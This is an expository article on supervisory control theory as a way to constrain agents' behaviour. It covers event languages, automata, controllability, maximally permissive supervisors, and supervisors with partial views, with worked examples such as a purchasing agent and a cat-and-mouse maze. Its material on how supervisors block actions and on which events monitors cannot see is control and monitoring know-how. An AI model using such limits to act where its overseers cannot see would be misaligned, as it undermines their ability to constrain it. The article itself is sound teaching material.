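# Supervisory control theory as a way to constrain the behaviour of agents

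## Event sequences, automata and norms

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for systems whose behaviour consists of separate events, such as a machine starting a job, a packet arriving or a robot entering a room. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham began it in the early 1980s. The user supplies a model of everything the system can do and a description of what it is allowed to do. An algorithm then uses these to compute a supervisor, a controller that follows events as they happen and blocks some of those that could come next. The theory was first applied to factories, communication protocols and databases. Researchers have since applied it to software agents, groups of agents under common rules, agents that learn and, most recently, language models that call outside tools.

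Applied to agents, supervisory control theory is an attempt to determine whether a machine can take a model of what agents can do and a rule about what they may do, and compute the restriction that enforces the rule. A precise answer requires comparing the model with the rule, so the theory treats both as sets of event sequences.

### Events, strings and languages

An event is an instantaneous, labelled occurrence, such as an agent's action or a change in its environment. A model's alphabet, Σ, is its finite set of event labels. One example in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Hands-On Python Software Tool* (Cai, 2024) is a warehouse robot that moves among six areas. Its alphabet has three events: move up, move down and move right.

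A string is a finite sequence of events. The empty string, ε, contains no events, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ, including ε. In Cai's warehouse, the string "up, right, down, right" takes the robot from its station via the storage shelves to the order drop-off point. A prefix of a string is any initial part of it, so this string has five prefixes, from ε to the whole string.

A language is a set of strings. The prefix closure of a language L, written L̄, contains every prefix of every string in L, and a language that equals its prefix closure is prefix-closed. The set of event sequences a system can generate is always prefix-closed, because a robot that makes a fourth move must already have made the first three.

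Strings record the order of events but not their clock times. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), call such models "logical" and distinguish them from timed and probabilistic ones. In a logical model, a rule's deadline therefore has to appear as its own event, such as a time-out.

### Automata and completed tasks

Most interesting languages are infinite, so nobody can write them out as lists. An automaton is a compact way to describe one. It has a set of states, an initial state and a transition function, which takes the current state and an event and gives the next state. The function is partial, meaning that it has no value for events that cannot occur in the current state. Ramadge and Wonham call the automaton a "generator" because they think of it as a device that starts in its initial state and produces events by following its transitions.

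The closed behaviour of an automaton G, written L(G), is the set of all strings that G can generate from its initial state. For the warehouse robot, L(G) contains "up, right" but not "down", since no downward route leaves the robot's station. The automaton has only six states and eight transitions, but L(G) is infinite because the robot can go back and forth between the shelves and the area below them any number of times.

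Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and here the plant is the model of one or more agents and their environment. The theory's proofs about a supervisor apply only to the strings in L(G). If the real robot can fit through a gap that the model leaves out, the proofs do not cover what happens next.

The marked states are those that count as completed tasks, and the marked behaviour, Lₘ(G), is the set of strings in L(G) that end in a marked state. A string in Lₘ(G) can still break a rule. In the warehouse, the only marked state is the drop-off point. The string "up, right, right, down" ends there, but it takes the robot through the human workers' station, which Cai puts off limits for safety.

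An automaton is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every reachable state. Formally, every string in L(G) is a prefix of some string in Lₘ(G), so the prefix closure of Lₘ(G) equals L(G). The warehouse robot is nonblocking because some route leads from every area to the drop-off point. Cai's example of a blocking automaton models an office printer that breaks down, after which its owner may fix or dump it. Once it is dumped, no event is possible and no marked state can be reached. A system that cycles forever through unmarked states with no way out is also blocking, even though events continue to occur.

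Whether a supervisor is nonblocking depends on which states the modeller marks. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) describes a machine under a rule that permits dismantling only after n breakdowns and forbids repair from then on. A supervisor can enforce the rule, but the result is blocking, because no string that ends in "dismantle" can continue to a marked state. If the modeller marks the dismantled state, the same supervisor is nonblocking. The definitions have been stable, and *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) uses the same notions of prefix, closed behaviour and nonblocking as the papers of the 1980s.

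### Two users of one resource

Ramadge and Wonham give a small example of building a model of several agents from models of single agents. Two users share one resource. Each user is an automaton that cycles through three states, Idle, Request and Use. The first user's events are request₁, take₁ and release₁, and the second user's are request₂, take₂ and release₂. Idle is both the initial and the marked state, so a completed task is a full cycle.

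The shuffle product of the two automata models their joint operation when they act independently. Its nine states are pairs, with one state from each user. Each event changes only the state of the user it belongs to. From (Idle, Idle), request₁ leads to (Request, Idle) and request₂ leads to (Idle, Request). Each user's three transitions are available at each of the other's three states, so the product has 18 transitions. It is nonblocking because both users can always finish their cycles.

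In this product, both users can be in Use at once, because the string "request₁, request₂, take₁, take₂" belongs to its closed behaviour and ends in (Use, Use). A rule that the two users must never both be in Use removes that state from the nine, along with the two transitions into it and the two out of it. The table lists the events that remain possible in the other eight states.

| | User 2 in Idle | User 2 in Request | User 2 in Use |
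|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 in Idle | request₁, request₂ | request₁, take₂ | request₁, release₂ |
| User 1 in Request | take₁, request₂ | take₁, take₂ | release₂ |
| User 1 in Use | release₁, request₂ | release₁ | (removed) |

To enforce the rule, a supervisor only has to block take₁ while user 2 is in Use and take₂ while user 1 is in Use. The smaller system is still nonblocking, because a user waiting in Request can proceed once the other releases the resource.

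The synchronous product generalises the shuffle product, in which automata share no events, to automata that share some. A shared event occurs only when every automaton with that event in its alphabet can execute it, and those automata then make their transitions together. When a private event occurs, only the automaton it belongs to makes a transition, as in the shuffle product.

Suppose the resource has a lock with two states, Free and Busy. The events take₁ and take₂ lead from Free to Busy, and release₁ and release₂ lead back. The lock shares these four events with the users, while request₁ and request₂ are private to their respective users. In the synchronous product of the lock and the two users, take₂ can occur only when user 2 is in Request and the lock is Free. Only eight of the 18 combinations of states are reachable, and they are the eight in the table. The lock is thus an automaton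 for the rule, and the synchronous product applies the rule to the plant.

A product of nonblocking automata can itself be blocking, so it has to be checked. Cai gives an example of two nonblocking automata that share two events but allow them only in opposite orders. Neither shared event can occur in the product, so the private events keep repeating and no marked state can be reached.

### Norms as sets of histories

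A norm is a rule stating what agents must, must not or may do. If a full record of the events so far is enough to determine whether the agents have complied with a norm, that norm divides the strings in Σ* into those that comply and those that do not. The complying strings form a language, which fully describes the norm for the purpose of enforcement. Two norms in force together correspond to the intersection of their languages, since a history has to comply with both.

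The condition about the observer is a real restriction, because a norm against misleading customers has no language until somebody has decided which events in the alphabet count as misleading a customer. The theory takes that decision as given. Ramadge and Wonham say explicitly that they assume a description of the desired behaviour is available and do not address how to arrive at it.

The theory uses histories because many rules depend on how a state was reached. A list of forbidden states is enough for the two users unless they must also take the resource in the order in which they asked for it. Under that rule, the right next event in the state (Request, Request) is take₁ if user 1 asked first and take₂ if user 2 did. Because the state is the same in both cases, deleting states or transitions from the plant cannot express the rule. An automaton for it has to split (Request, Request) into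 two states, one for each order of requests, which brings the number of permitted states from eight back to nine.

Cai's version uses a variant of the printer example in which the owner can sell the printer. The rule is to fix it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. Both breakdowns lead to the same state of the plant, so the rule needs its own automaton to distinguish them. Cai then forms the synchronous product of that automaton and the plant, as with the lock.

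### Why a finite automaton has bounded memory

A language is regular if it is the marked behaviour of an automaton with finitely many states. The standard algorithms can handle only regular languages, and some rules one might want are not regular. The current state is the automaton's only record of the past, so it treats two histories that lead to the same state alike from then on. An automaton with n states can therefore distinguish at most n kinds of history.

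No finite automaton can mark exactly the histories that comply with the following rule: an agent that earns and spends credits one at a time must never have spent more than it has earned. (Ramadge and Wonham give the same language for a factory buffer, where nobody can take out more parts than went in.) Suppose that an automaton with n states could do this. The n + 1 histories that consist of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n earnings outnumber the states, so two of them, with i and j earnings and i smaller than j, end in the same state. If the agent then spends j credits, it complies with the rule after j earnings but breaks it after i earnings. The automaton ends in the same state both times, so it cannot separate the two cases.

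In practice, a cap usually makes it possible to represent the rule with finitely many states. If the balance can never exceed N credits, N + 1 states are enough to record it, plus one for histories that have already broken the rule. Recording the order in which two users arrive, or counting breakdowns up to a fixed n, takes finitely many states for the same reason. Ramadge and Wonham's general theory allows infinitely many states, and so includes counters and unbounded queues. They require a finite number when they turn to computation, and the same requirement applies if a machine is to compute the restriction.

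### Kinds of norm and two ways to enforce them

A prohibition rules out an event or a situation, such as both users being in Use. Its language consists of the histories in which the forbidden thing has not happened. That language is prefix-closed, because once a history contains a violation, every continuation of it does too.

An obligation requires an agent to do something, normally before a deadline or some other event. For example, a user who has taken the resource must release it before the time-out. A history complies if no time-out occurs while the user holds the resource. An obligation with no deadline is harder to capture because the agent might still comply later, so no finite history violates it. A modeller can choose to mark only the states in which no obligation is outstanding. Nonblocking then guarantees that the agent can still comply, but not that it will. For properties such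 as eventual compliance, Ramadge and Wonham describe an extension of the theory to infinite sequences, in which one can require a system to return to certain states infinitely often.

A permission states that an agent may do something. Requiring a system to stay within a language of complying histories protects permissions only weakly, because a supervisor that blocked nearly everything would also meet the requirement. To secure a permission, a designer can add a second language of histories that must remain possible. Ramadge and Wonham treat the problem of finding a supervisor whose controlled system allows every history in the second language and none outside the first.

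Regimentation enforces a norm by making its violation impossible. In the two-user system, this means blocking take₁ or take₂ whenever it would lead to (Use, Use), which removes that state from the model. A sanction leaves the violation possible but attaches a consequence to it. All nine states then stay in the model, and an event such as a fine or a suspension follows any visit to (Use, Use).

A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense regiments behaviour by preventing events. It cannot cause events or prevent certain ones, such as a breakdown. Whether it can regiment the two users' behaviour therefore depends on whether it can block take₁ and take₂.

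## How a supervisor is synthesised (1982–1989)

The modeller must specify, as a fact about the plant, whether a supervisor can block take₁ and take₂. An operating system that hands out the resource can refuse a user, so both events are controllable, but it cannot prevent a power cut. Ramadge and Wonham built their theory on this difference between controllable and uncontrollable events, which determines what a supervisor can regiment.

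### Plant and supervisor

In 1980 engineers studied discrete-event systems mostly through simulation, queueing models and Markov chains. They designed the control logic by hand, in pseudo-code that they tried out, checked informally and corrected. In their short history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out that this work contained control problems but often did not clearly separate the controller from the system under control. Without that separation, engineers had no general problem that an algorithm could solve.

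The theory first appeared in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* by Ramadge and Wonham (1982). Wonham and colleagues describe its reception as ranging from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought the use of finite automata was trivial, and control engineers thought it was irrelevant. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The full version, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* by Ramadge and Wonham (1987), appeared in the third journal they tried.

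In their 1989 survey, Ramadge and Wonham concede that separating the plant from the controller can look artificial, particularly in computer applications. They keep the separation because it distinguishes the designer's requirements from the constraints the physical system imposes. When the plant contains an agent, the agent's decision-making is part of the plant, and the supervisor is separate from it. The supervisor needs a correct model of which events can occur and the power to block some of them, but it does not need the agent's cooperation or a model of how the agent reasons.

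The alphabet Σ splits into a set Σc of controllable events and a set Σu of uncontrollable ones. A supervisor can block any event in Σc at any time, but it can never block events in Σu, such as breakdowns, lost packets or outside disturbances.

A supervisor is a function f that assigns to every string w in L(G) a set f(w) of events permitted next, and every such set must include all of Σu. The definition assumes that the supervisor sees each event as it occurs. Write L for L(G), Lₘ for Lₘ(G) and L(f) for the closed behaviour of the plant under f. Then L(f) contains ε, and it contains wσ (the string w followed by the event σ) exactly when three things hold:

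- w is in L(f);
- f permits σ after w;
- the plant can execute σ after w, so that wσ is in L.

The marked behaviour under supervision, Lₘ(f), is whatever part of Lₘ survives, that is, Lₘ ∩ L(f).

Under this definition, a supervisor cannot choose an event. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coffee machine that may follow either of two recipes: one grind and two brews, or two grinds and three brews. Pressing the button is uncontrollable, while grinding, brewing and pouring are controllable. After the first grind, the supervisor permits both a second grind and a first brew, and the recipe depends on which the machine does next. The model does not specify how the next event is selected. Control engineers usually think of a controller as forcing events to happen, which is why, according to Wonham and colleagues, the theory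 adopted the word "supervisor".

As defined, f is an infinite table with one entry per history. Engineers implement it with an automaton that follows the events and lists the permitted events at each state. They can also run the automaton alongside the plant, as in the synchronous product, so that a missing transition blocks the event. The lock in the two-user system works this way, with no transition for take₁ or take₂ while it is Busy. It is a legitimate supervisor if and only if both events are controllable, because a supervisor's automaton must have a transition for every uncontrollable event that the plant can execute at that point.

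### Controllability

Let K be the language of histories that a designer would like the supervised system to have. K is controllable with respect to L if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

Here K̄Σu is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to a string in K̄. The condition requires every such string that the plant can generate to be in K̄, so no uncontrollable event that the plant can execute leads out of K̄. The intersection with L exempts strings the plant cannot generate, because an uncontrollable event does no harm where the plant cannot execute it.

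The condition is stated for one uncontrollable event, but it covers sequences of uncontrollable events of any length. If no single uncontrollable event can lead out of K̄, the string after each such event is still in K̄, so the next one cannot lead out either. Ziller and Cury's *On the Supremal L-Controllable Sublanguage of a Non Prefix-Closed Language* proves this equivalence by induction on the number of events.

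Suppose that user 2 is a privileged program and the operating system cannot refuse it the resource, so take₂ is uncontrollable. The language of histories that avoid (Use, Use) is then no longer controllable, because the string "request₁, request₂, take₁" complies with the rule but take₂ can follow it and cannot be blocked. A supervisor can still enforce the rule by acting earlier. It permits take₁ only while user 2 is Idle, and then blocks request₂ until user 1 has released the resource. If request₂ is also uncontrollable, the supervisor can prevent simultaneous use only by never letting user 1 take the resource. How much the supervisor must restrict the users to enforce the same rule therefore depends on which events it can block.

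Checking controllability takes little computation. According to Ramadge and Wonham, it requires on the order of mn steps for a plant with m states and an automaton for K with n states, because the check only has to compare the events available in each pair of states.

### When a supervisor exists

Ramadge and Wonham give two existence results, one for each kind of behaviour:

- For a nonempty K ⊆ L, a supervisor f with L(f) = K exists if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable.
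- For a nonempty K ⊆ Lₘ, a supervisor f with Lₘ(f) = K that leaves the system nonblocking exists if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

The proof of sufficiency also constructs the supervisor. For each w in K̄, let f(w) contain all of Σu and every controllable σ for which wσ is still in K̄. The history starts as the empty string ε, which is in K̄ because K is nonempty. A controllable event can occur only if it keeps the history in K̄, and an uncontrollable event keeps it there because K is controllable, so the history never leaves K̄. Since f blocks no event that would keep the history in K̄, the system can also generate every string in K̄.

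For the converse, suppose K is not controllable. Then some string w in K̄ can be followed in the plant by an uncontrollable event σ such that wσ is not in K̄. Any supervisor that lets the system produce w must also let it produce wσ, so no supervisor can achieve exactly K̄.

The condition K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K concerns which histories count as finished. In the two-user system the state (Idle, Idle) is marked, so the empty string ε already counts as a completed task. A designer might want the task to count as complete only after each user has had the resource once. K would then exclude ε, but ε is in Lₘ and is a prefix of every string in K, so the condition fails. A supervisor can only block events, which cannot unmark a state. The designer therefore has to build the stricter notion of completion into the plant's model, with extra states that record which users have had a turn. The condition holds automatically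 for norms that only remove histories passing through forbidden states.

Ramadge and Wonham state these results for a plant that is nonblocking without a supervisor. The argument above does not depend on this assumption, so it also covers plants in which an unsupervised agent can get stuck.

### Why there is a best supervisor

Many norms are not controllable as they stand, so a supervisor has to enforce something stricter. Blocking every controllable event is often a trivial way to do this, which is why, as Wonham and colleagues explain, the theory also requires the controlled behaviour to be as rich as the norm allows. However, asking for the "least restrictive" solution makes sense only if one exists, and many design problems have several incomparable compromises instead.

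K has exactly one largest controllable sublanguage, because any union of controllable languages is controllable. Let the languages Kᵢ be controllable and contained in K, and let s be a prefix of some string in their union. That string belongs to one of the languages, say K₁, so s is in the prefix closure K̄₁. If an uncontrollable event σ can follow s in the plant, then sσ is also in K̄₁, because K₁ is controllable, and so sσ is a prefix of a string in the union. No uncontrollable event that can occur in the plant therefore leads out of the union's prefix closure, so the union is controllable.

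At least one controllable language is contained in K, since the empty language is trivially controllable. The union of all such languages is also controllable and contained in K, so it is the largest of them. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage of K, written K↑. If two supervisors both enforce a norm and each permits something the other blocks, a third can enforce the norm while permitting everything that either of them permits. The condition K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K is also preserved under unions, so the same reasoning holds when the system must be nonblocking.

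K↑ also determines whether a norm K is compatible with a permission, given as a language A of histories that must remain possible. A supervisor that enforces K and preserves A exists exactly when K↑, the largest achievable language within K, contains A, because if K↑ does not contain A, no smaller achievable language within K does. Ziller and Cury cite this as the solution of the basic synthesis problem.

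Closure under union holds in this set-up but not in all extensions of it. Ramadge and Wonham warn that an optimum may not exist once a model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. An optimum may also not exist when the supervisor sees only some of the events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) lets supervisors force events as well as block them, defines a matching notion of controllability, and still proves closure under union by a similar argument.

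### Computing the largest controllable language

The definition of K↑ as the union of a possibly infinite family gives no way to compute it. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, supplied one by characterising K↑ as the largest fixpoint of an operator Ω on languages, that is, the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. In the notation of the 1989 survey,

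Ω(J) = K ∩ sup{T : T = T̄ and TΣu ∩ L ⊆ J̄},

where sup picks out the largest language T with the stated properties. Given a candidate J, the operator keeps those strings in K that never pass through a dangerous history, meaning one after which an uncontrollable event can lead out of J̄. The computation starts with K₀ = K and sets Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ) until nothing changes.

Ω may have to be applied more than once. When it discards strings, the prefix closure shrinks, so an uncontrollable event may now lead outside the closure from a history that was safe in the previous round. Histories further back from the violation become unsafe in this way, until the supervisor can block the event that leads to them.

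On automata the same computation is a matter of deleting states:

1. Form the synchronous product of the plant and the automaton for the norm, and delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every state at which the plant can execute an uncontrollable event that leads to no remaining state.
3. Delete every state from which no marked state can be reached through the remaining ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything, then drop the states that the system can no longer reach from the start.

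If the initial state remains, the resulting automaton is the supervisor, and it disables exactly the controllable events whose transitions were removed. If the initial state was removed, K↑ is empty and no supervisor can enforce the norm on this plant while keeping it nonblocking.

If the plant has m states and the automaton for K has n, their product has at most mn states. Every iteration except the last removes something, and Ramadge and Wonham give mn as the bound on the number of iterations. Each iteration takes polynomial time in m and n, so the whole computation does too. But m grows exponentially with the number of agents in the plant, so the bounds grow exponentially too. The computation is routine for models of moderate size. The free Python package that accompanies Cai's textbook performs it with core functions that date from the 1990s.

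### A purchasing agent

An example is a software agent that buys goods for a company. It is idle in state 0, holds a quote in state 1 and has placed an order in state 2. The goods may then arrive (state 3), or the seller may raise the price (state 4). Paying the raised price takes the agent over its budget (state 5). Only state 0 is marked, so a task is complete when the agent is idle again. The norm is that the agent must never overspend.

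| From | Event | To | Can the supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | quote | 1 | yes |
| 1 (quote in hand) | cancel | 0 | yes |
| 1 (quote in hand) | order | 2 | yes |
| 2 (order placed) | delivered | 3 | no |
| 2 (order placed) | price rise | 4 | no |
| 3 (goods delivered) | pay | 0 | yes |
| 4 (price raised) | pay | 5 | yes |

The norm forbids state 5, so the computation deletes it. The only event that leads there is "pay" in state 4, which is controllable, so the supervisor can block it. But "pay" is also the only way out of state 4. Blocking it leaves the agent stuck with an order it can neither pay for nor drop, unable to reach a marked state. Step 3 therefore deletes state 4.

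State 2 is now unsafe because the price can rise there, the supervisor cannot prevent it, and the rise leads to a deleted state. Step 2 therefore deletes state 2 as well. The supervisor can block "order", the event that leads into state 2. State 1 remains because the agent can still cancel and return to state 0. State 3 is removed too, because nothing leads to it any more.

Two states remain, and the supervisor's only rule is to forbid ordering in state 1. In terms of languages, K consists of the histories that start and end in state 0 and avoid state 5, and Ω(K) contains only repetitions of "quote, cancel". Applying Ω again changes nothing, so Ω(K) is K↑. The most permissive supervisor that satisfies the norm on this plant therefore lets the agent collect and cancel quotes but never buy anything.

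The result depends on requiring the supervisor to be nonblocking. A designer who requires only that the agent never overspend can use the existence result for closed behaviour. The prefix-closed language of all histories that avoid state 5 is already controllable, and its supervisor disables only payment in state 4. Under that supervisor the agent can buy goods, but it may get stuck on any order.

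The result also depends on which events are controllable. If the supervisor could not block "order", state 1 would be unsafe too, and the supervisor would have to stop the agent from asking for quotes. If it could not block "quote" either, state 0 would be deleted too and no nonblocking supervisor would exist.

If the agent has one more controllable event, a refund that leads from state 4 back to state 0, the computation deletes only state 5. State 4 now has another way out, so it remains, and so does state 2. The supervisor permits quotes, orders, cancellations, refunds and payment on delivery, and blocks only payment in state 4. It can permit "pay" after a delivery and block it after a price rise because its decisions depend on the history.

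The refund gave the agent a way to recover after a price rise. The norm stayed the same, and the supervisor gained no new power over prices. If the company requires that the history "quote, order, delivered, pay" remain possible, that requirement is incompatible with the norm on the original plant but compatible with it once refunds exist.

A small change to the example shows an easy mistake in programming step 3. Suppose "cancel" in the original plant is replaced with "new quote", a controllable event that leaves the agent in state 1. Once state 2 has been deleted, the agent can request new quotes for ever but can never return to state 0. The algorithm that Ziller and Cury published in 1994 deleted an unmarked state as blocking only if its sole outgoing event led to a deleted state. State 1 still has "new quote", so that algorithm would have kept it and produced a blocking supervisor. After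 discussion with a group at the University of Toronto revealed the flaw, Ziller and Cury added a note correcting it. The corrected algorithm checks at the end whether every remaining state can still reach a marked one, and resumes deleting if not.

### The cat and the mouse

In the worked example in their 1989 survey, Ramadge and Wonham put two agents, a cat and a mouse, in a maze of five rooms numbered 0 to 4. They remark that the animals could stand for autonomous vehicles in a factory. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. Each door is for either the cat or the mouse, not both, and all but one of the doors are one-way.

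| Animal | Doors |
|---|---|
| Cat | 2→0, 0→1, 0→3, 1→2, 3→4, 4→0, and 1↔3 in both directions |
| Mouse | 4→3, 3→0, 0→4, 0→2, 2→1, 1→0 |

The supervisor can close any door except the cat's two-way door between rooms 1 and 3. It must keep the animals in separate rooms and ensure that they can always return to their starting positions, while otherwise giving them as much freedom as possible.

The shuffle product of the two animals has 25 joint positions, and the norm forbids the five in which they share a room. The two positions with one animal in room 1 and the other in room 3 are also unsafe, because the cat can reach the mouse through the door that stays open.

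A less obvious deletion is the position with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3. The cat can move to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1, which gives one of the unsafe positions. The mouse can only move to room 0, where the cat is. The supervisor has to block all of these moves, which makes the position a dead end. The cat's only exit from room 2 leads to room 0, and the mouse's only exit from room 4 leads to room 3, so once one animal has left home, the supervisor has to keep the other one in.

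In the strategy Ramadge and Wonham report, either animal may leave while both are at home. If the cat leaves room 2, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam everywhere else. If the mouse leaves room 4, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse move among rooms 0, 3 and 4. The mouse cannot reach room 1 because the only way in is through room 2, where the cat is. Only six of the 25 joint positions remain reachable.

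This supervisor needs two states, one for when both animals are at home and one for when either is out. Ramadge and Wonham obtained it by computing the largest controllable language, then merging states of the resulting automaton that had compatible control decisions. The small size makes the supervisor's behaviour easier to check, because the policy fits in a few sentences even though the plant has 25 states.

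Most of the restriction comes from the one door the supervisor cannot close. If it could be closed, the cat could wait safely in room 1 while the mouse was in room 3, and then return to room 2. The position with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3 would no longer be a dead end, and both animals could be out at once.

### What "maximally permissive" promises

A supervisor that achieves K↑ is maximally permissive, meaning that it permits every history that any other correct supervisor for the same inputs permits. An agent's designer who finds it too strict can therefore relax it only by changing the norm, the nonblocking requirement or the plant, as when the purchasing agent gains a refund.

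The guarantee compares sets of histories and assigns no value to any of them. A logical model contains no costs, so the supervisor treats a cheap purchase and an expensive one alike as long as both comply. The model also contains no probabilities, so a single possible violation makes a state unsafe, however unlikely it is. The purchasing agent without refunds is therefore never allowed to order, whether the price rises after every second order or after one in a million. Ramadge and Wonham mention that dynamic programming, the standard method for Markov decision problems, can solve some synthesis problems, but with a minimax criterion, which also plans for the worst case.

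Nonblocking keeps a marked state within reach, but it also doesn't guarantee that the task will be finished. In the maze, the cat can leave room 2, enter room 1 and then walk back and forth between rooms 1 and 3 indefinitely while the mouse stays locked in room 4. The system is still nonblocking because the way home is always open.

The theory also extends to infinite strings, to cover requirements that something must eventually happen. Wonham and colleagues explain that one of the two properties a supervisor needs in that setting is not closed under union, so a largest achievable language, and therefore a best solution, need not exist. A fixed deadline is easier to handle. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) allows at most N events before the system reaches a marked state, and computes the largest sublanguage that respects this limit. Its algorithms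 run in polynomial time in the size of the automaton and in N. In the maze, such a limit would force the supervisor to keep the cat in room 2 from the start, because nobody can close the door between rooms 1 and 3 and the cat could otherwise pace between them endlessly.

Some researchers give up maximal permissiveness on purpose. In *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues translate control problems into forms that planning software can solve, and look for supervisors that are correct but not maximal. This is reasonable when any correct behaviour will do. It is harder to justify when the plant contains agents with purposes of their own, because the supervisor may stop them from doing things that break no rule.

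## Supervisors that see only part of what happens (1988–2005)

The supervisors described so far see every event as it occurs. Real monitors miss some events because, for example, cameras cover only certain corridors and an operating system logs only certain calls. In 1988, papers by Feng Lin and Wonham and by Randy Cieslak and three colleagues extended the theory to supervisors with partial views. Most of the theory still holds for a single supervisor, though there may no longer be a best solution. When several supervisors have different views, some of the questions cannot be answered by any algorithm.

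### Projection and observability

The alphabet Σ now also splits into observable and unobservable events, independently of the split into controllable and uncontrollable events. For example, an operating system may log a call it cannot refuse, or be able to withdraw a permission whose use it does not log.

The natural projection P turns a history into the supervisor's view of it by erasing every unobservable event:

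- P(ε) = ε;
- P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable, and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not.

Ramadge and Wonham also allow for a supervisor that detects an event but cannot determine which of two events it was. In either case, two histories with the same projection look the same to the supervisor, so it must permit the same events after both.

If the purchasing agent's supervisor sees neither deliveries nor price rises in the version with refunds, it cannot distinguish the histories "quote, order, delivered" and "quote, order, price rise". Paying is legal after the first but breaks the budget after the second, so the supervisor has to block payment after both. But once the goods have arrived, the agent can finish only by paying, so a nonblocking supervisor has to forbid ordering, and the agent can again only collect quotes. A supervisor that sees deliveries does not need to see price rises, because it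 can permit refunds throughout and payment only after a delivery.

Observability is the condition that rules out such conflicts. A prefix-closed language K is observable if, for all s and s′ in K with P(s) = P(s′) and every event σ,

if sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K.

In other words, if an event is legal after one history, it is also legal after every legal history that looks the same and at which the plant can execute it. For a nonempty prefix-closed K ⊆ L, a supervisor with the view P can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. The supervisor permits a controllable event whenever the event is legal after at least one legal history that matches what it has observed. Observability guarantees that the event is also legal after every other matching legal history at which the plant can execute it.

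### Why there may be no best supervisor

With full observation, two correct supervisors can always be combined into a third that permits everything either of them permits. Under partial observation, this is sometimes impossible. Suppose an agent can send one message to an outsider, which ends the session. It can open a confidential file first, but doesn't have to. The operating system can withdraw permission for either action, but it logs only messages. The norm forbids sending the message after opening the file.

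The plant's language is {ε, open, send, open·send}, and the norm removes only the last string. The remaining language is not observable, because ε and "open" look alike while "send" is legal after the first and illegal after the second. Two supervisors can enforce the norm:

- one forbids opening the file and permits the message, which gives {ε, send};
- the other permits opening the file and forbids the message, which gives {ε, open}.

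Each of the two supervisors permits an action that the other blocks, and no correct supervisor permits both. The union of the two observable languages is the norm, which is not observable. The designer has to decide whether the agent should be allowed to read or to write, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

A designer can also start from the histories that must remain possible. Prefix-closed observable languages are closed under intersection, so every language A has a smallest prefix-closed observable language that contains it. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) describes how to use this language to test whether a single supervisor, which need not be nonblocking, can preserve A and enforce a norm E. It can do both exactly when this smallest language lies inside the largest controllable sublanguage of E. In the file example,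 a supervisor can enforce the norm while keeping "send" possible, but not while keeping both "send" and "open" possible, because it would then have to permit "open·send" as well.

### Normality and a compromise

Lin and Wonham restored a unique solution by strengthening the condition. A prefix-closed K is normal if

K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K)),

where P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K. Every history of the plant that looks legal is then legal. Normality implies observability, and it is closed under union, because a history that looks like a member of a union looks like a member of one of the languages in it. So there is always a largest controllable and normal sublanguage.

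In the file example this is {ε, open}. The alternative {ε, send} is not normal, because it contains ε but not "open", and the supervisor cannot tell the two apart. A supervisor that achieves a normal language never blocks an unobservable event, because it sees the same history whether or not that event occurs. Requiring normality therefore leaves the designer with one solution and rules out a ban on opening the file, even if that ban would have suited the company better.

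Ramadge and Wonham's guideway example shows the same effect on a larger plant. Two vehicles travel one way from station A to station B over four track sections and must never occupy the same section. Traffic lights control entry to sections 1, 2 and 4, and detectors report every move except the one from section 1 to section 2. The legal behaviour has 30 states, and its largest controllable and normal part has 26. Under the resulting supervisor, the second vehicle waits at A until the first has entered section 4, and the light at the entry to section 2 is never used. If that light were red, the second vehicle could safely enter section 1 as soon as the first reached section 3. A normal supervisor cannot use the light this way, because it would have to block a move that no detector reports.

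For a controllable K, observability and normality coincide if every controllable event is observable. Suppose that K is controllable and observable, and that some history leaves K but looks the same to the supervisor as a history in K. Because K is controllable, the event at which the first history leaves K must be a controllable one, and is therefore visible. The history in K must then have the same event at the same point in the record. Observability implies that the first history is still in K after that event, which is a contradiction. K is therefore normal, and a best supervisor exists. A designer who logs every action that the system can refuse thus avoids the problem of the confidential file.

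Where such logging is impossible, relative observability, a condition between observability and normality, sacrifices less legal behaviour than normality does. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) fixes a reference language larger than K and compares each legal history with every history in that language that looks the same to the supervisor, not only with those in K. Merging two languages does not change this set of comparisons, so relative observability, unlike observability, is closed under union. It gave less restrictive results than normality on the guideway and on a model of automated factory vehicles. *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (2016) introduced an operator, much like Ω, that computes the largest controllable and relatively observable sublanguage of a regular norm.

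### What partial observation costs

Checking whether a given language is observable takes polynomial time, which Ramadge and Wonham credit to John Tsitsiklis. Producing the supervisor is harder, because the plant may be in any of several states after each observation and the supervisor's decision depends on that whole set. A plant with m states has 2ᵐ − 1 nonempty sets of states, so an automaton with one state per set can be exponentially large. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, note that no polynomial-time algorithm produces the supervisor, even when a proof shows that such a supervisor exists. A running supervisor can avoid building the full automaton by storing only the current set and updating it after each visible event.

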